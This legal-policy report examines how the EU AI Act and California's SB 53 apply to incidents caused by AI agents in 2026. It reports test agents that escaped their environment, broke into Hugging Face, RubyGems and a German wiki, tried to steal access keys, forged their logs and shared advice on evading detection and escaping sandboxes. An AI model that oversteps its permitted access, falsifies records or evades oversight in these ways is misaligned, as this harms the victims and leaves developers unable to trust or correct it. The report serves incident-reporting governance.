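*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office, and GovAI also reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities. The paper argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, although similar ones in future may not be.

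A company may brief a regulator early even when it does not have to, so notifying an authority does not show that the law required it. OpenAI later filed a formal serious incident report about a different episode, in which its agents took over a German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the wiki episode met the legal definition. Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in therefore has to be determined from the Act.

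The episode clearly meets the first requirement, an incident or malfunction, because the agents left a test environment and attacked a company, which their provider had not planned. Nobody had misused the model, so the main difficulty in the GTG-1002 case does not arise here.

The episode fits the four harms in Article 3(49) less well. No source reports deaths, serious harm to health or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The private database records might have included personal data of people in the EU. Access to that data could count as a breach of fundamental-rights law, but under the Commission's draft guidance only if it happened on a large scale. Stolen copies of files are also a poor fit for serious harm to property, because the owner can still use the originals.

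The better basis for reporting is the Commission's view that providers must also report serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure. In the GTG-1002 case, this basis depended on whether a breach of someone else's computers counts. That question matters less here, because the agents also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure, twice gaining administrator access to a service that other tests relied on. A breach of the machines on which a provider develops and tests its models falls well within even the narrow reading, which excludes other people's computers. OpenAI could still object, as any provider could, that the Commission's view goes beyond Article 3(49).

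### Does the Act cover testing before release?

A stronger objection is that the Act does not apply at all. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. The attack grew out of a test, and the research model behind about 95% of the attackers had never been on the market. OpenAI had no plans to put it on the market either. On a literal reading, the Act therefore does not apply to this model.

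The exception in Article 2(8) for testing in real-world conditions does not fit this case well. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to collect data, but OpenAI had intended to keep its test inside the laboratory.

The objection does not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol if it was already on the EU market in early July, because further testing by the provider does not take a model off the market. About 35 of the 700 attacking agents (5%) ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. One would be enough under the Code of Practice, which applies when a model's "involvement" led to a breach. But under the but-for test in the draft guidance, OpenAI could argue that the other 665 agents would have broken in anyway. It could then owe no report for either model, relying on the exclusion for the research model and the causation argument for GPT-5.6 Sol.

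The Commission could answer that the Act can apply because of a model's effects on the EU market, wherever the model was when it caused them. This reading has some support. An attack on another company is not research, testing or development in any ordinary sense, even if a test led to it. The recital on incident reporting refers to incidents caused by the development of a model as well as its use. Another recital relieves providers of their duties for models they use only for their own internal processes, but only if people's rights are not affected. The Act also applies to foreign providers of AI systems when people in the EU use the systems' output, which shows that lawmakers had effects in mind, although stolen files do not fit the usual meaning of output.

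Article 2(8) is binding, whereas recitals only help to interpret it, which weakens this answer. A provider could also argue that the exclusion would be worth little if it stopped applying whenever a test went wrong. But the exclusion is presumably meant to let companies experiment without regulatory paperwork when nobody outside the company is exposed, and Hugging Face was exposed.

The incident is arguably reportable under the EU AI Act, and the case for that is stronger than under California's SB 53. Herbosch's conclusion is a scholarly opinion, and the rest of this reasoning is inference. Only the Court of Justice could settle how far Article 2(8) extends.

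### When the AI Office should have heard

OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, so it would have to submit an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. For the attack on Hugging Face, the deadline would be 25 July.

The reporting deadline for the breach of OpenAI's own systems could be much earlier. On 27 June, according to Axios, responders traced a security alert to agents using the message board to move through the network. Counting five days from then puts the deadline at 2 July. Counting from the start of the security investigation on 5 July puts it at 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. The AI Office could hardly have prevented the attack with a day's notice, but writing the report would have required someone to describe what the agents had been doing. The leaders who handled the July incident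 did not know about the message board.

If the earlier breach was not yet serious, as OpenAI might argue, it was at least a near miss. Hennis points out that the Code requires signatories to reassess their whole safety framework if near misses suggest that a model's systemic risks are no longer acceptable. The early warnings therefore have some legal significance even without a duty to report them.

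All of these dates fall before 2 August 2026, when the AI Office began enforcing the Act (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). A late report in July would probably have had no consequences. If a required report was still missing on 2 August, the Commission could argue that the breach was continuing. Since then, the Commission has also been able to follow up an informal briefing with a binding request for information and fine a company that answers it incorrectly.

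The AI Office's public complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security, so Hugging Face, as a victim of the attack, could not have used it to report OpenAI. OpenAI's employees could have used a separate whistleblower tool, which lets them stay anonymous.

### Whether it mattered that there were 700 agents

Neither law makes reporting depend on the number of agents, so the legal elements would have been the same if a single agent had done everything the group did. Under SB 53, the 700 attacking agents probably count as two frontier models. A single agent that forged its logs could in principle satisfy SB 53's deception category, and a single agent that broke into Hugging Face could cause a serious incident under the EU AI Act.

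The number of agents matters more as evidence of increased risk. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have. One reason is that some experiments ended the run of the agent that tried them. For example, agents that were about to finish left behind small programs that reported how the scorer worked after the agents had stopped. A lone agent would have learned nothing from this because its run would have been over. If working in groups lets a model do more damage, an assessment based on single agents underestimates the damage it can do, which supports a finding of materially increased risk.

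The spread of log forging among the agents also matters. One agent posted its method to the board, others tested and improved it, and nearly a hundred ended up using some version. Forgery in 96 transcripts is much harder to dismiss as an accident than forgery in one, although these are not 96 independent cases because the agents copied the method from one another.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems for assuming that a single system causes each incident. They fear that nobody will be clearly responsible when several systems cause harm by interacting. That problem barely arises here, because every agent ran on an OpenAI model in an OpenAI test. OpenAI was the only company that could owe a report, and it held nearly all the records.

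The episode's size did make the facts harder to establish. OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its own agents to an attack that Hugging Face had stopped a week earlier, and the falsified logs became public only at the end of August. Neither law required the outside investigation that revealed the falsified logs. OpenAI invited the investigators and, Wijk and colleagues report, limited their work to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Without that invitation, the best evidence that the attack met SB 53's definition might never have become known outside OpenAI.

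## Smaller break-ins by test agents in 2026, and what counts as one incident

Test agents at OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into several smaller targets in 2026. None of these break-ins did much damage on its own, so it matters whether a developer may judge each one separately or must add them together.

### The German website

OpenAI's agents turned DseWiki, a 25-year-old German site where programmers shared notes, into a message board. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had permission only to read the site, but Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reports that they exploited a web request that let them write to it.

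Four outside researchers reconstructed the episode. They attributed 14,666 edits between 11 May and 2 July to 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The agents chose these names themselves, so one agent may be counted twice.

The agents clearly interacted. They left later agents test answers and advice on escaping the sandbox, and they fought the moderator who was trying to remove their posts. The episode involved a single-developer collective, as did the later attack on Hugging Face.

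TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the moderator had to clean up thousands of pages, but the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown any measurable harm. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials learned of the takeover weeks before it became public on 4 September. The exact date would show whether they learned of it before or after the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

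### RubyGems

In May, OpenAI's agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download Ruby code. A related service automatically builds documentation for each new package, and the agents' packages made its servers fetch public documents from British government websites. According to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI had asked the agents to fill out spreadsheets and write reports as a test, and they used RubyGems as a makeshift web browser.

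RubyGems closed new registrations for four days and removed over 500 packages. After it reopened, the agents published another 88 by 18 June, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio*.

The researchers also found that agents had tried to steal other users' access keys through a previously unknown flaw. With such a key, an agent could have published code under another person's name. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that the RubyGems team found no evidence that the theft succeeded, but that the researchers could not rule it out entirely. OpenAI says it has been unable to confirm the attempt.

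The number of agents involved at RubyGems is unknown. They opened a new account every two to three minutes, but one agent can open many accounts. Published reports call them a swarm but don't describe any messages between them. RubyGems was probably a multi-agent episode, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for the German website.

It is also unclear when OpenAI found out about the attack. The researchers believe it never told RubyGems that its agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, writes that OpenAI either had failed to find the attack in its own logs or knew about it and kept quiet. In the first case, the reporting periods under SB 53 and the Code of Practice would have started only when the researchers contacted OpenAI.

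### Anthropic's tests

On 30 July Anthropic announced that three versions of Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. It found these cases by reviewing more than 141,000 tests. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which helped run the tests. Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice* reports Anthropic's statement that Claude did not escape or deliberately try to escape in any of the cases.

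Mythos 5, one of the three versions, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the Python equivalent of RubyGems, according to TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA*. Anthropic has not named the three organisations, and none of these accounts includes an estimate of their losses. The earliest case went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

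No public account describes an agent in one test communicating with an agent in another, so the Anthropic cases are best treated as separate acts by single agents, not as a multi-agent episode. They are a useful comparison because their main connection is a faulty test setup.

### What the AI Office received

On 7 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Sources disagree about which incident it concerned. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, a Reuters story, says it was the takeover of the German website. Hennis said the same on a trade site the next day. But on 18 September Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had formally reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the German website takeover.

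Euractiv's version is more likely. Regnier was answering questions about the German website, but the remarks attributed to him by Swissinfo and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) mention only "an incident report". Reporters could easily have assumed he meant the website. Hennis and TNW relied on Reuters or the same briefing, so they add little independent evidence. Euractiv wrote later and dealt with each incident separately. Both versions could be partly right if OpenAI described the website in its report on Hugging Face. The Commission has not published the report, so the question remains open.

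A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. This is not a decision that OpenAI broke the law, and Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

For Anthropic, the public record contains only an informal briefing. On 31 July, Commission officials said both companies had told them about their incidents before publication. One official added that the Commission would consider following a more formal procedure.

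If an incident is reportable, an informal briefing does not replace the report. A briefing can be a phone call, and the company chooses when to make it, what to mention and whether to call again. Article 55 requires the company to report without undue delay and to include possible corrective measures. Signatories of the Code of Practice must also follow its list of contents and send updates. Regnier said companies had to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they planned.

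Informal contact may still have spared companies some early scrutiny. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, in late August, mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with it. In October the AI Office sent requests about the incidents to both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

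An official said then that the Commission would not apply the Act during testing, but that it would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. This interpretation strengthens the case for reporting the German website incident, since the victim was in the EU. Its effect on the Anthropic cases depends on where the three unnamed organisations operate. No court has tested the Commission's interpretation.

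### One event or several?

The break-ins at the German website and RubyGems could be parts of one event. Both were under way by 11 May. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the RubyGems agents retrieved 49 of the same files as the agents on the website, using the same methods. However, most of the files were different, and nobody has shown that the two groups of agents communicated or came from the same test.

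Published sources count the incidents differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor with AI-generated entries. One entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), covers only the German website. Another, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines it with the Hugging Face incident. According to Punto Informatico, The Wall Street Journal counted RubyGems as the seventh attack by OpenAI's agents. Fortune (2026) reported on further websites the researchers had found.

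The number of incidents depends on how they are counted. Anthropic's first three cases are three incidents if each victim counts separately, but arguably one if cases with the same test setup are counted together. A third method is to treat the agents' actions as one incident if they had a common plan. By that method, the German website looks like one incident, because the agents built and used the board together, and Anthropic's cases remain separate.

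### Adding harms under SB 53

SB 53 requires a "single incident" only in its definition of catastrophic risk. The known harm from all three sets of events combined comes nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. What counts as one incident would matter in a larger case. Suppose one faulty test setup lets a developer's agents into 200 companies, and each loses $6 million. The total is $1.2 billion, but no single company's loss is close to the threshold.

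The argument for adding the losses together is that the developer made one mistake, and correcting it would have prevented all of them. SB 53 also focuses on whether the developer's own activity materially contributed to the disaster. When an insurance policy limits the payout per "occurrence", American courts often treat losses with the same cause as one occurrence, although those cases would not bind a court interpreting SB 53.

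The objection to grouping harms by common cause is that "single" has to exclude something. If sharing a model were enough, a developer would have to add up every theft its model committed over several years, and the word would have almost no effect. This is a convincing objection to adding harms merely because they involve the same model, but it is less convincing when the common cause is a faulty test setup, which lasts for a limited time and has an identifiable fix. A court could reasonably call the 200 break-ins one incident, especially if they happened within a few days.

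Anthropic's cases would be harder to combine because they began in April and involved three versions of Claude. Unlike copies of one version, different versions may count as different models, which would give a developer a second objection to adding the harms together.

A developer would want its incidents counted separately when the harm is close to the threshold, but as one when the penalty is at stake. Penalties under SB 53 apply per violation, so a company that failed to report ten reportable incidents could owe up to $10 million, but perhaps only $1 million if they counted as one.

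Deception of the developer does not have to be a single incident or reach a particular size, so a series of small deceptions could help show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. But the three sets of events provide little evidence of deception. The RubyGems agents did not try to hide, and many put "oai" in their package names. Agents on the German website exchanged advice on avoiding human detection, but exchanging advice is not itself deception, and the takeover of a dormant wiki is weak evidence of a risk of mass casualties.

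Based on the public facts, none of the three sets of events is reportable under SB 53. Mission Local also says that the law did not cover the German website or Anthropic's cases, but does not attribute this view to Cal OES.

### Adding harms under the EU AI Act

The European definition covers "an incident or malfunctioning" that leads to harm. Latham & Watkins paraphrase "malfunctioning" as "malfunction", which suggests one event, but the Act's word can also describe a condition that continues for weeks. If the same fault causes a model to break into many websites, the break-ins could together count as one malfunctioning.

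This does not settle whether harms to different victims can be added together, because the harm itself must also qualify. The answer differs for each of the four harms. The table is based on the Act's wording and the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems.

| Harm in Article 3(49) | Can small harms add up? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | No | The harm must be serious for at least one person |
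| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Rarely | Ten short outages are still reversible |
| Breach of fundamental-rights law | Probably | The draft looks for interference on a large scale, which can consist of many small breaches |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Unclear | Pollution accumulates, but the draft's property test asks whether an owner can still use a particular item |

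The argument for adding together property damage across owners is that the Act does not require it all to fall on one owner. A fault that destroys €500 worth of equipment at each of 10,000 firms does €5 million of damage, and it would be strange to call that trivial. The argument against is that whether damage is "serious" would then depend on how widely a provider sells its model. Minor faults in a very popular model could add up to almost any total, and the AI Office would receive many reports about them.

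Similarly, grouping minor breaches in one report does not make them a serious cybersecurity breach. The RubyGems case is arguably reportable by itself, because the agents ran code on another service's servers and tried to steal keys from a registry that many programmers use. Anthropic's cases are arguably reportable too, because its models entered three organisations' systems. Both arguments depend on the broad reading, under which a breach of someone else's computers counts.

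The case for reporting the German website incident is the weakest. The best argument is probably harm to property, because for weeks the owner could not use the site normally as a wiki for programmers. But hardly anyone had been using it, so it is hard to call the harm serious. Counting it as one incident with RubyGems would not strengthen the case much, since the combined incident would be serious almost entirely because of RubyGems.

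Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, because the reports it knows of cover the worst break-in but not the smaller ones. But if OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, the Code's rule on connected patterns means that its updates should describe any connection it has found with the German website or RubyGems incidents, even if neither required its own report.

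## Where harm spread across many deployers falls outside the definitions

The table gives the result for each episode under each set of rules, as if every rule had applied at the time, and the element that decides each result. Except for Cal OES's view of the Hugging Face case, the results are inferences from the legal texts and the public facts.

| Episode | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Developers' own criteria |
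|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | No: promoting a token is not listed conduct | No: no listed harm, and the model was too small | No: Ayrey ran the bot himself on an altered Meta model |
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | No: humans supervised the agents | Arguable: does a breach of other organisations' systems count? | Unclear: Anthropic has not published its definition of a safety incident |
| Moltbook's exposed database | No: a badly configured database is not listed conduct | No, unless an AI coding tool's error caused the leak | No: the fault was the platform's |
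| Malicious OpenClaw add-ons | No: no evidence that a billion-dollar loss was foreseeable | Arguable: did an agent carry out the theft? | OpenAI's, if its model broke a safety constraint |
| Instructions planted on Moltbook | No: no known harm | No: no known victim | OpenAI's, if its model obeyed them |
| Attack on Scott Shambaugh | No: the damage was to his reputation | No: no listed harm | OpenAI's, if its model wrote the post |
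| Hugging Face break-in | Arguable, though Cal OES says no: did the deception demonstrate increased catastrophic risk? | Arguable: does the Act cover tests before release? | OpenAI's: the agents went outside their task |
| German website | No: no injury and little deception | Arguable but weak: was the harm to a dormant site serious? | OpenAI's: the agents had permission only to read |
| RubyGems | No: no injury and little deception | Arguable: does a breach of another service count? | OpenAI's: the agents attacked a real service |
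| Anthropic's test break-ins | No: no injury and no known deception | Arguable: does a breach of other organisations' systems count? | Anthropic's: the runs left their permitted scope |

Almost every result in the California column would be the same if one agent had acted alone. A single bot that promotes a token does nothing on SB 53's list, and a single agent supervised by a spy has human oversight. The documented episodes therefore hardly test how the law handles harm spread across many deployers. None is known to have caused a very large loss of that kind, although nobody has added up the losses from the OpenClaw add-ons.

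### How much harm

The harm threshold excludes more episodes than any other element of the definitions, and it applies equally to single agents. A $900 million theft is below California's threshold whether one agent took the money or a thousand did.

Arnold and Llerena object that if developers report only deaths and massive damage, the government learns little that it would not already know. This is convincing for an explosion or a power cut, but less so for diffuse harm, because a billion dollars lost in small amounts by millions of people may never make the news. A report of such losses would be unusually valuable, but someone would first have to notice that they are connected.

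### One incident or thousands

The single-incident requirement in SB 53 can be hard to apply even when only one agent is involved. If one agent steals from a different customer every day for a year, its developer can argue that there were 365 incidents. But those thefts share an operator, instructions and a set of logs. When thousands of businesses run their own agents on several companies' models, there may be no common operator or faulty test setup, and the agents' influence on one another may be all that connects the losses.

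Influence of this kind can be enough for people to call many actions one event. Fernández Ashman and colleagues give the example of the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. Many firms' programs took part, but people gave the crash one name because it was short and each sale helped set off the next. SB 53 would not have covered it because the law does not count lost share value.

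Moltbook's agents rarely responded to one another, so their influence on one another would be a weak reason to treat harms there as one incident. The case for grouping harms from the malicious add-ons is stronger, because investigators traced the add-ons to 12 publisher accounts. SB 53 does not specify what connects separate losses, but it seems sensible to ask whether the harm spread from agent to agent or merely happened in many places at once.

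### One model or several

The singular nouns in both laws ("a frontier model", "an AI system") cause difficulty only for groups of agents that mix models, and they probably exclude very little. In practice, they divide an event among the companies involved. Under Article 73, for example, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider looks for a causal link between "the AI system", meaning its own system, and the incident. Each company compares its own part with the definition, and nobody has to assess what the group did as a whole.

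### Causation through interaction

When a group of agents is involved, several may have contributed to the harm, and it might have happened without any particular one of them, whereas an agent acting alone either caused the harm or did not.

Suppose agents on two companies' models attack the same bank at the same moment, and either group could have emptied it alone. Under the but-for test in the European Commission's draft guidance, each provider can deny that its agents caused the loss, because the other group would have emptied the bank anyway. California's "materially contribute" standard works better here, because each model did about half the work, which is hard to call immaterial.

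The but-for test is in the draft but not the Act, so a court could use another test when causes overlap. Article 73 also requires a report once the provider has established a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link. This helps when the evidence is incomplete, but not in the bank case, where complete evidence shows that neither group was necessary.

### Nobody sees the whole

A developer does not have to report an incident it never learns of. This can happen with a single agent, as when the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh switched between several companies' models. With thousands of deployers, it can happen without anyone arranging it, because each deployer, developer and victim sees only a small part of the event.

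*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) describes most agents as "virtually invisible", unlike ships, whose location and ownership others can track. The AI Office wants developers to watch their models more closely. At a meeting in July 2026, it told signatories of the Code of Practice that monitoring after release can include analysis of how people use a model, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Such analysis would show each developer more about its own model but nothing about its competitors' models.

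Agents that act in public are easier to find. Hennis points out that the Code's suggested monitoring methods include searching public forums, which could have revealed the agents on the German website. Any developer could also have read Moltbook. But if two companies' purchasing agents exchange private messages, no outsider can read them, and each developer may hold only part of the context.

The authorities also have only partial information. The AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models and the systems they build on their own models, while national authorities supervise most other systems, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Article 73(11) requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident. Once Article 73 takes effect, the Commission could therefore notice that forty notifications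 from eleven countries describe the same event, but the harm reported in each one would first have to qualify as a serious incident by itself.

Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer often can't tell whether such a definition applies until it knows what happened, which is the information incident reports are supposed to produce. The problem is worse for cross-deployer collectives, because the developer may have no way to get that information.

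### Models that are too small or too open

The computing thresholds exclude cases involving a single agent as well as those involving a group. In SB 53's opening findings, reproduced by AGORA, the California legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that it might then need to pass another law.

For now, SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold, but does not encourage companies that have trained only small models to do the same. Anyone may still use the form for members of the public. By January 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The required review does not cover the definitions of "critical safety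 incident" or "catastrophic risk", so it could bring smaller models within the law but would not address the single-incident problem.

Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer under either law. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that an open licence can remove some documentation duties in the EU, but not for models with systemic risk. SB 53 has no exception for open weights, and its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying and modification. Reporting is still difficult in practice because the developer usually has no logs from other people's computers.

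Large and small models in a group can cause harm together, and incident reports may then leave out whatever happened through the small ones.

### A hypothetical: 2,000 warehouses lose $1.2 billion

Suppose 2,000 independent warehouse companies use agents to pay suppliers and run conveyor belts, and the agents exchange messages about deliveries. Over one weekend, agents start moving their companies' spare cash into an outside investment scheme, against their instructions, and the practice spreads among them. The scheme collapses, and each company loses $600,000.

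Assume that both laws apply, that nobody supervised the transfers, that an employee who made them would have committed theft, and that a loss of this size was foreseeable. Developers A and B are above both laws' computing thresholds, and the developer of the open-weight model is below both.

| Model behind the agents | Companies | Loss | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A's | 900 | $540 million | 45% |
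| Developer B's | 600 | $360 million | 30% |
| A small open-weight model | 500 | $300 million | 25% |

#### Under SB 53

The result depends on how one counts.

| Method of counting | Largest total | Who must report? |
|---|---|---|
| One incident | $1.2 billion | A and B |
| One incident, with losses through frontier models only | $900 million | Nobody |
| One incident for each model | $540 million | Nobody |
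| One incident for each company | $600,000 | Nobody |

If the whole weekend is one incident, both developers probably have to report it. The definition covers a model that materially contributed to more than $1 billion in damage, even if the model did less than that by itself. A's 45% share and B's 30% share are hard to call immaterial. The total would have been $660 million without A's share and $840 million without B's, so each was needed to pass the threshold.

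The open-weight model's share was also needed. B's lawyers might therefore propose the second method of counting, because the law concerns frontier models and this model is too small to be one. But the law refers to damage "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model", and the $300 million arose from that incident even though no frontier model moved the money. A and B would then have to report partly because of losses through a model whose developer has no duty to report.

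If the losses count as 2,000 separate incidents, neither developer has to report them, because each loss is a tiny fraction of the threshold. The same would be true if 20,000 companies lost a total of $12 billion.

The best evidence that the losses were a single incident is the messages that spread the practice. If they show one agent passing it to the next over a weekend, the losses are connected in much the same way as the sales in the Flash Crash. If each agent came up with the practice independently, the losses look like 2,000 similar events with, at most, a common cause. But neither developer holds all the messages. A's records show at most $540 million in losses, so A could conclude in good faith that the event was far below the threshold. To learn otherwise, it would need figures from B and the open-weight users, and SB 53 gives it no right to either.

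These results use the narrow reading of SB 53, on which the harm itself must pass the threshold. On the broad reading, the $540 million could be enough if A's agents could foreseeably have caused more than $1 billion in losses in the same incident. If each company's losses are counted separately, the incident does not qualify even on the broad reading, unless one warehouse could have lost that much.

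#### Under Article 3(49)

The European definition has no billion-dollar threshold, so the number of incidents matters much less. The agents disobeyed their instructions, which is a malfunction. A company that has lost $600,000 can no longer use the money, so each loss is probably serious harm to property even if it is a separate incident. Under the Code, A and B would each have to report within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. Each could cover its own customers in one grouped report if it met the deadline for the earliest loss, as act legal explains.

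The open-weight model's developer has no duty to report, but the 500 companies that used its model might still appear in another developer's report. If an agent on A's model passed the practice to an agent on the open-weight model, A's agent may have *indirectly* led to that company's loss. A's report should then include the loss, as far as A knows of it. A would have a good argument for leaving it out if several other agents had suggested the same practice, because the loss would probably have happened without A's agent.

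The European result is much less certain if each loss is smaller. If the same $1.2 billion were spread across two million households, each would lose $600, which for most households is not serious harm to property in the ordinary sense. The result would then depend on whether a provider must add the losses together.

The Commission's draft gives some support for adding losses across deployers. A footnote advises that assessments of seriousness should generally consider the "scale and scope" of the harm as well as its monetary value. For property, the draft also lists effects on the livelihoods of communities and "ripple effects" on related operations. These factors are difficult to apply to one household at a time. However, the draft's main test is still whether the owner can use the property, which weighs against adding losses together. The draft also does not cover general-purpose models,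 and nothing in it suggests that A must add B's losses to its own.

#### With one injury instead

Now suppose the money is safe, but a different practice spreads among the agents. To save time, they skip a safety check they were told to make before starting a conveyor belt. At one warehouse, the belt injures a worker's hand.

Under SB 53, the size of the total and the number of incidents no longer matter, because the loss-of-control category requires only that loss of control of a frontier model caused "bodily injury". Agents that ignore a safety instruction probably fit the Assembly committee's description of models acting harmfully without a human's direct control. If A's model ran the belt, A probably has to report. B might also have to report if its agent passed on the practice, although B's link to the injury is weaker.

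The result depends heavily on two details. Nobody has to report if the open-weight model ran the belt and had learned nothing from A's or B's agents. Nobody has to report either if the warehouse had told its agents to work faster without mentioning the check, because the agents would then have been doing what their users asked.

In the EU, the injury must be serious harm to health. Under the draft, even a temporary impairment of a body function is enough, so a broken hand would count and a bruise probably would not. In California, a bruise may still be a bodily injury, so a developer could have to report one bruised hand to the state but not $1.2 billion in losses at 2,000 companies.

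### The criticism that the guidelines assume one agent

In January 2026 Fernández Ashman and two colleagues criticised the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that each incident is a single event, caused by one system, with a simple path from cause to harm. They argue that some of the most serious risks come from interactions between systems, and that this kind of harm can build up through many small events. They had already raised these points in the Commission's consultation. Two of the three work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems.

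The criticism of the draft's examples is fair, because a company consulting them after two agents had misled each other would find no case like its own. The draft still leaves some room for incidents involving groups of agents, since it counts "unexpected system behaviour" as an incident or malfunction whatever prompted it, and it quotes the OECD's broader definition.

Most of the critics' own cases would fall outside Article 73 even if the guidance covered interactions between AI systems. In one, pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market reacted to one another, and prices rose without explicit coordination. Article 73 would not apply because setting fuel prices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The algorithms also worked as intended, and paying a few cents more for petrol is not obviously one of the four harms.

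They also argue that the GTG-1002 campaign would not be clearly reportable under the draft because the harm came from the cumulative effect of many small tasks. But the tasks led to identifiable break-ins, and each successful break-in is an event by itself. The bigger problem is that Claude Code is not a high-risk system, so only Article 55 could apply.

Their example of falsified data spreading through AI systems in a power grid is closer to the purpose of Article 73. But if the provider already had an equivalent reporting duty under another law, the Act would require it to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

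Article 73(7) describes the Commission's guidelines as guidance "to facilitate compliance", though Fernández Ashman and colleagues also expected them to become binding in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), so the Commission still has time to add multi-agent examples before the rules matter in practice.

They also objected that the draft gave outsiders no structured way to report. The AI Office has since opened complaints and whistleblower tools, but these only partly solve the problem. Help Net Security describes the whistleblower tool as a channel for people with a professional connection to a provider. An academic who notices a pattern across several companies' agents could use only the complaints tool, which does not cover Article 55.

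Two of the three critics, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, had been more positive about the Code of Practice, calling it the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interaction between agents. Their later objections are best read as criticism of the Article 73 guidance, not of the European rules as a whole.

### Whether existing rules already cover enough

The word "indirectly" in Article 3(49) affects only causation. A defender of the current rules could point out first that it covers a chain of agents, and that it can bring harm done through an uncovered model into a covered developer's report, as in the warehouse case. But three problems remain in the dentists example from the start of this report: agents working as intended are not a malfunction, a $600 loss is not serious, and a developer does not have another company's logs.

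Data-protection and cybersecurity laws address more of the criticism. At least six of the ten rows in the opening table involve a break-in, stolen passwords or leaked data, which such laws may have required someone to report. The number of these laws is also growing. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes the deadlines. Financial firms must report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, and operators of essential services must report serious disruptions within 24 hours under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

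In the draft, the Commission also connects these reports to the AI Act. If the provider of a high-risk system learns that an operator has reported a severe disruption under NIS2, and that the provider's system caused it, the provider should treat an irreversible disruption as a serious incident. An operator's report can therefore lead to a provider's report, but only if the provider hears about it. The Commission has yet to specify how the different duties fit together.

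These laws work best when someone breaks into a system or data leaks. In the warehouse case, the agents used payment access that their companies had given them. They stole no personal data, and nobody exploited a vulnerability in the usual sense. The banks carried out valid instructions, so they might have no incident to report either. Even where one of these laws applies, its reports describe what happened to each victim and may not mention AI. If 900 companies each reported a loss, an official would need some other reason to suspect that one model had caused them all.

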